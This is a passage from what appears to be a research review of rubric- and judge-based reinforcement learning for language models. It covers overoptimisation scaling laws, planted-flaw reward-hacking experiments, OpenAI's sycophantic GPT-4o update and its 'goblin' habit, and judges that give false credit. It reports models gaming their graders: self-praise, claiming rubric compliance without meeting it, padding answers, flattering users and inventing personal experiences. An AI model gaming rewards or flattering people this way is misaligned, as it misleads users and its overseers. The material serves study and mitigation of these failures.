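Huang and colleagues collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and trained a model called Rubicon on about 5,000 prompts. Training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often made the model worse overall, so they trained it on instructions first and on creative and emotional tasks afterwards. Rubicon's average score rose by 5.2 points to 70.5, while DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 68.1.

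The abstract links this gain especially to the humanities, but three of the seven benchmarks test instruction-following. The largest improvement, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. The two writing benchmarks improved by 4.1 and 4.5 points. Adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so the number of rubrics doesn't explain the result.

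One rubric rewards plain, restrained narrative with concrete details and penalizes anything that sounds artificial or preachy. In one sample answer illustrating its effect, Rubicon was asked when it had felt most alive and told a story about alpine wind on a mountain. The story sounds more human than a typical chatbot answer, but the model invented the experience, so a rubric for authentic style evidently doesn't stop a model from making things up.

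Research plans are harder for a program to check. Goel's team used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with a rubric and a reference plan for each goal. A second model chose the best example from each paper. The policy saw only the goal, while a frozen copy of the same model graded its plan using the rubric and reference plan, which made grading easier than planning. A rubric item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and cost. The team penalized plans longer than 750 words because plans had kept getting longer in early runs.

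Tests on a smaller policy, graded by the outside model Claude-4-Sonnet, measured the effects of these choices separately. The policy's plans met 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with all of the choices included. The share after training was 20.9% without the goal-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the policy to imitate the reference plans reduced the share to 3.4%.

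Three large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the main 30-billion-parameter policy's plans in several fields. Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12–22% in their abstract and 10–15% in the main results section. The policy trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had learned something general about plans, or at least about which plans graders prefer.

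### What laboratories document

Several of these teams worked at companies that build their own large models, but they trained small open models and didn't describe how their employers train commercial ones. AI companies have documented some uses of learned judges in products, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2. Goel and colleagues cite the Chinese company Moonshot AI as having used prompt-specific rubrics to improve its Kimi model's writing. OpenAI's "universal verifier", supposedly a judge for many kinds of task, is known from press reports, which are much weaker evidence than a technical report that names the judge, the prompts and the tests. The published experiments therefore show that rubric rewards can improve small models, but not how much of the best commercial models' ability comes from such training.

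### Gains from meaningless rewards

A policy can also improve when its reward contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. In the first version of the paper, they also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

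They attribute the random-reward result to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit is 20%. If the model currently chooses a word 2% of the time, an update gains nothing by raising that above 2.4%. For a word it chooses 85% of the time, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, but the lower limit of 68% still applies. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the limits block more of the downward pushes on common choices, so over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

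Before training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math wrote 65% of its solutions as computer code, without running the code, and these solutions were more often correct. The training raised that share to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack a similarly helpful habit, often did not improve with the same rewards.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's original training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorized answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is and can't replace informative ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers often measure gains from reinforcement learning against weak baselines. The Spurious Rewards team reports supporting evidence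 in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where an irrelevant prompt, with no training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt.

On any of these explanations, a higher score after training doesn't prove that the reward was good. Four of the five rubric studies used Qwen models for their main results. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run on meaningless rewards as a control. The rubric studies' main comparisons lack this control, but some have a reasonable substitute. If GRPO or DPO were only bringing out a useful habit, training on plain ratings should have worked about as well as training on rubrics. But rubrics beat plain ratings in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and in Viswanathan and colleagues' study, using the judge without a checklist lowered the scores. Goel's team also trained a Llama model, whose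 score rose from 4.9 to 18.5. The content of the rubric very likely contributed to these gains. Bhattarai's team compared their policy only with its starting point and an imitation-trained version, so their study can't separate the rubric's effect from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### Gains that independent graders confirmed

Bhattarai and colleagues' rise from 26.1% to 71.7% has the least independent support, because the training judge also graded the final answers. They acknowledge that the policy may have learned to exploit that judge. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench result is somewhat better supported. The training judge also graded those answers, but against physicians' criteria that the policy hadn't trained on in the main experiment.

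Answer keys provide a fully independent check and show modest improvements, but only on tasks whose answers can be checked. Both teams' policies improved on GPQA-Diamond, a test with four options per question. In Bhattarai's study, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. The starting model did no better than guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning to state an answer in the required form. The same policy gained 2.8 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.9 on GSM8K, a set of school problems. These figures come from one training run without error estimates. Rubicon gained 4.1 points on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, which is about one more problem solved. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the checklist-trained policy gained 1.3 points, but Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on that test are probably noise.

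For unverifiable tasks, the best evidence is a human study by Goel and colleagues. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained model and its starting version for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the work took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale. All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan for 31 of them.

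The large models that graded plans in the other fields agreed only loosely with the experts. On the pairs that both judged, the models' agreement with the experts' majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their grades may reveal an average improvement across many plans, but they are unreliable for a single plan. The gains in medicine and the other sciences were measured only by these models' grades.

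The experts judged the plans without carrying them out. The trained model's plans won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on scientific thoroughness. They won only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility, because training had made them more complicated. As training went on, the policy's own judge scored the plans as more economical, while Claude-4-Sonnet scored them as less economical.

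## Why does optimising against a fixed judge eventually stop helping?

Some drift between the training judge's scores and an outside grader's, like that in Goel's study, is almost unavoidable. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the harder training selects for high scores, the more overrated answers it reinforces.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both vary by the same amount from answer to answer. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. The other point is error. More generally:

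expected quality above average = (score above average) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. The formula assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. This is the simplest case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Random error alone can't make answers worse, though. In the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so more training would still help, only less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to grow as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers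 longer than any in that data, past the point where extra length helps.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied how far developers can optimise against a judge before quality falls. Measuring quality with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so they treated the score from a preference model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as judges. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each judge and tracked how the large model scored its answers.

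They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers, the judge picks its favorite, and no training takes place. With both methods, true quality first rose and later fell, while the small judge's score kept climbing. Developers call this overoptimization. The researchers fitted a curve to each method, using the square root of the KL divergence, d, as the distance from the starting policy:

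best of n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The constant a sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors overtake them.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first law gives these values:

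| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain. Beyond about 150, each additional sample makes the chosen answer worse on average, even though the judge scores it higher. At d = 4, the policy has lost all of its gain.

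The researchers found these formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Under the second law, quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain, so distance can't be used to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted true quality against the judge's score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

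Training directly on preferences, with no separate judge, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second law also fits methods like DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Larger judges and more data

In the worked example, halving b to 0.125 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles the best gain. Larger judges had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, the judge's size hardly affected a, so nearly all the benefit of a larger judge came from b. But b fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the judge's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about the same amount.

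More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

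Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the brackets arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't do better than that. The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the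 number of comparisons. Allowing more brings no gain and risks overoptimization.

Square roots of logarithms grow very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by 41%, and doubling the ceiling for a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter preference model as the true standard, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest judge the tests couldn't distinguish the two. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

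AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because finished games kept adding labels. Gao and colleagues used their law to calculate that replacing the judge k times while training a language model, each time with one trained on fresh labels, would raise the final gain by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, and they tested neither assumption.

Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because it treated the large model's score as the true quality. The only errors were therefore the small judge's failures to imitate that score. Human raters add another source of error, since they sometimes prefer answers that only look right. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

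### Errors about the best answers do the most damage

A judge can be right about most answers and still spoil the training if it is wrong about the best ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from the known solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(original probability) × e^(score / β)

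β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. Nearly two-thirds of the trained policy's answers then come from the top tenth by score, and fewer than 1% come from the bottom half. The policy hardly ever writes the low-scoring answers any more, so the judge's mistakes about them cost almost nothing.

A judge might rank the worse half of the answers correctly and the better half in reverse, so that the best answer gets a middling score and a middling answer gets the top score. By the paper's formula, the trained policy first learns to avoid the bad half, and its win rate against the original rises to about 63%. As β gets smaller, the policy settles on the middling answer and its win rate falls back towards 50%. If the judge instead reverses only the worse half, the win rate climbs towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking just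 the top 10% correctly is nearly enough once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the original. They assume that the judge always gives equally good answers the same score, which no real judge does.

Real judges seem to be weakest when comparing answers from stronger models, which is where accuracy matters most. The team had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, had a smaller model score pairs of answers with them, and compared the results with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The rubric scores picked the preferred answer in 66% of pairs from a weak model, but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. The team counted ties as errors, so the 40% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. They probably often failed to distinguish between two good answers.

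The remedy was to show GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers and have it write criteria that separate them. Two answers about a patient with serious symptoms, for example, tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging, which only one met. Repeating this for several rounds with strong answers raised accuracy on good pairs to between 48 and 49%.

Policies trained on the original medical rubrics improved quickly and then got worse. Those trained on rubrics refined with a varied set of strong answers kept their gains much longer, but eventually declined too. In the main medical comparison, refinement raised the win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which may inflate that result, but the score on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, also rose from 30.0% to 35.1%. Accuracy on the best answers can't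 be the whole explanation, because the rubrics that were most accurate on pairs of good answers did not produce the best policy.

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Gao and colleagues found that penalising distance from the starting policy helped no more than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the policy's true quality was the same with the penalty as without it. They caution that this could depend on their training settings.

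In theory, a KL penalty can fail much more badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often the judge makes enormous errors. Suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t², so that one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 attempts raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are the same as before. The penalty is therefore tiny, and the average score rises even though the answers are no better. With more extreme answers, the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

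This requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments quality fell instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Independence is the most likely to have failed, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice.

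They also looked for heavy tails in two open preference models and found little sign of them, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A search for high-scoring text in one model found only strings that a normal language model would almost never write. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and raise its average score by 0.03, a change that a penalty would easily prevent.

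A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because when the maximum score is 1, no rare answer can score high enough to make up for 99,999 ordinary ones. Standard rubric scores are bounded, but they still allow the more ordinary failure, in which the policy learns to write poor answers that get full marks.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

In a normal training run, researchers can't see true quality, and a judge's flaws are mixed together. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by deliberately adding a flaw. In its set-up, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer with a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the sum, and the researchers record the first judge's score separately.

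They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and medical prompts from HealthBench. The planted features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. They dated the start of reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without a rise in quality, to the first step at which a gap had opened between the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

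| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | fixed structure | not reported | never |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
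| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | blessing phrases | not reported | never |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how easily the policy discovers the flaw, which they call discoverability. The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to learn that self-praise increased its reward. Training did not initially discourage features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Within each set of prompts, the order of the ratios exactly matches the order in which hacking began, but there are only six cases.

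Exploitability is how quickly a trick spreads once the policy has found it. In five of the six runs, the trick became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The fixed structure spread much more slowly, apparently because it is hard to write. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the particular words every time and the blessing phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time. It produced the structure only 66% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected how fast the structure spread, although a larger bonus did make hacking start sooner.

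The researchers suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn that the judge rewarded it, and they say longer training might have changed the outcome. GRPO can only reinforce what appears among the sampled answers, so a flaw in the judge can go unnoticed until the policy happens to produce an answer that exploits it. A 500-step run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound.

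The damage varied with the planted flaw. Training on HealthBench without a flaw raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the preference for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with the preference for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a flaw. The grader may also favour self-praise, in which case anyone relying on that test would have missed the problem.

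Outside such an experiment, nobody has a clean score to compare with. The team also built an agent that reads training logs without seeing the clean score. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which inspected sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases.

### Sycophancy and goblins in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably favoured those answers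 too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

This case is less tidy than Gao's or CHERRL's, because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards rather than simply training too long against one judge. But it clearly shows that a test can have the same flaw as the reward. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users, and the results, including thumbs-up ratings, were good. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

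A second case is closer to CHERRL's preference for particular words, but nobody planted this one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later found that "Nerdy", a personality users could select, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style also favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words.

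OpenAI applied this reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but during training the creatures also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from the Nerdy training, and that reusing the model's answers as examples for later training could reinforce it. In March 2026 it retired the personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already training on data with many mentions of goblins, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

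## How do models score well on a rubric while getting worse?

A rubric should be harder to exploit than a single overall score, because the policy earns points only for specific things that a judge can look for in the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested how well this holds up over long training runs. They didn't plant a flaw in the judge, as the CHERRL team did, but the judge still misapplied the criteria and gave policies points for answers that didn't meet them. Policies also wrote worse answers that did meet the criteria, because the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

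The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and an otherwise identical run used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies' answers but played no part in training.

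Before training, the team compared each judge's marks with the panel's majority verdict. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly generous. In science, 19.8% of its marks gave credit that the panel refused, and 4.4% refused credit that the panel gave. Generous errors are the dangerous ones in training because a policy can raise its reward by learning to trigger them.

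### Credit that the panel rejects

To separate real improvement from false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the policy every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

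Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the 3-point one. Then 3 of the 10 newly credited points are false, a rate of 30%. A credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

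The policies did improve at first. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then stalled and ended at 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the weak-judge policy similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper's text gives this loss as 25% of the gain, but the scores in its table give 19%.) The strong-judge policy reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

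The team collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs, had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each, and sorted the descriptions into three types of error. The table gives an invented example of each type.

| Judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Advises both fluids and rest" | advice to drink fluids |
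| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "States that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care" | "Very young babies can become ill quickly" |
| Accepts a related point as the required one | 29.4% | "Gives the maximum number of paracetamol doses in 24 hours" | "Follow the dosing instructions for paracetamol" |

The judges' most common mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, even though the grading prompt explicitly told them to mark such a criterion as unmet. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors are inherent in checking rubrics rather than specific to one model. However, both judges used the same grading prompt, which could explain some of the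 similarity.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which the policy increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the user had asked for. The judge could still give these answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer tell them apart on those prompts. The researchers had the judge regrade the answers, instructing it to quote the text that supported each mark and not to reward bare claims.

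### Better with the rubric, worse without it

An incomplete rubric would be a problem even with a perfectly accurate judge. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts that remained after excluding ties, the panel favored the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

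Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Training with the weak judge did more harm, lowering the overall rating in medicine by 2.26 points. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its starting point, but it won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against it.

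The instructions for the rubric-free comparison told the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A panel without this guidance might have rated the trained model higher. But the drop in factual correctness isn't a matter of taste, and other researchers have found a similar reversal. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), policies trained on ordinary rubric scores won only 10.6% of comparisons with their starting model on RubricHub's medical prompts, and 22.1% on HealthBench.

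Mahmoud and colleagues did not have human experts compare the trained and untrained answers. They did check the panel's marks on individual criteria against those of medical and science experts, using answers from older models. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal importance to met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, so the panel was hardly better. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

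Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall, since the experts in Goel's study preferred the trained model's plans. Unlike Mahmoud's team, Goel's team penalized length.

### What the rubrics count

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward content too freely and penalize faults too little. They used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize faults, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%.

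During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add advice to consult a doctor to almost any answer, whether or not the reader needs it.

The imbalance is hard to avoid because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't foresee everything a model might get wrong. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every medical error, but it requires the judge to know medicine, which self-contained criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

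The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the team didn't test it by training on rebalanced rubrics. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with inclusion (−0.01). The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly by saying more, which fits the explanation.

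They also cite HealthBench, where fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and the effects were weaker, with the overall rubric-free rating falling by only 0.24 points. But the policy never trained on its criteria and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so HealthBench's better balance can't explain the smaller fall.

### Stopping at the right moment

If new credit becomes mostly false late in training, developers could stop earlier. The training judge's score won't tell them when, because it keeps rising, and a panel of large models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

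gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Each log-probability is divided by the answer's length. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was narrowest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score. Stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so using the gap had a small advantage.

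The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't reflect anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when grading without the rubric.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric in its instructions. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 when it answered without the rubric. The model could already write most of the required content when told what to include, and training only partly taught it to do so unprompted.

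### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) try to slow the decline by making the reward less predictable. At each training step, they drop a random subset of each rubric's criteria, usually 30 to 50%. They drop the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare the answers. Without dropout, a policy might learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, because this satisfies "well organized" on any topic. With dropout, the summary raises the reward only on steps that include that criterion.

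Dropout doesn't change which answers lead on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the variance it adds to an answer's lead over its group is:

f(1 − f) × sum of (points gained on each criterion)²

Suppose f is 0.5 and an answer leads by 6 points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the lead is sometimes 6 and sometimes 0, so its variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9. If it comes from six criteria worth a point each, the variance is 1.5. The average lead is 3 points in both cases. Noise should therefore slow a model's learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

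In one study, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them on other sets of rubrics. When training used every rubric criterion, Sonnet's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. Sonnet's score for the science model fell 21.5 points from its peak. That model's late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Dropping half the criteria during training reduced the science model's decline to 16.4 points.

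| Largest policy (8 billion parameters) | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly raised the best score, so it mainly helps developers who train past the peak. Dropping similarly worded criteria together did better than dropping them independently, because no near-duplicate of a dropped criterion was left to reward the same trick. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers also did slightly worse, perhaps because it favored the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

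Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. Its average score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the gains in medicine could be chance. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing. Sonnet always graded with a rubric, so none of these experiments tested whether dropout reduces the harm from criteria that the rubric lacks.

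### Attacking rubrics before training

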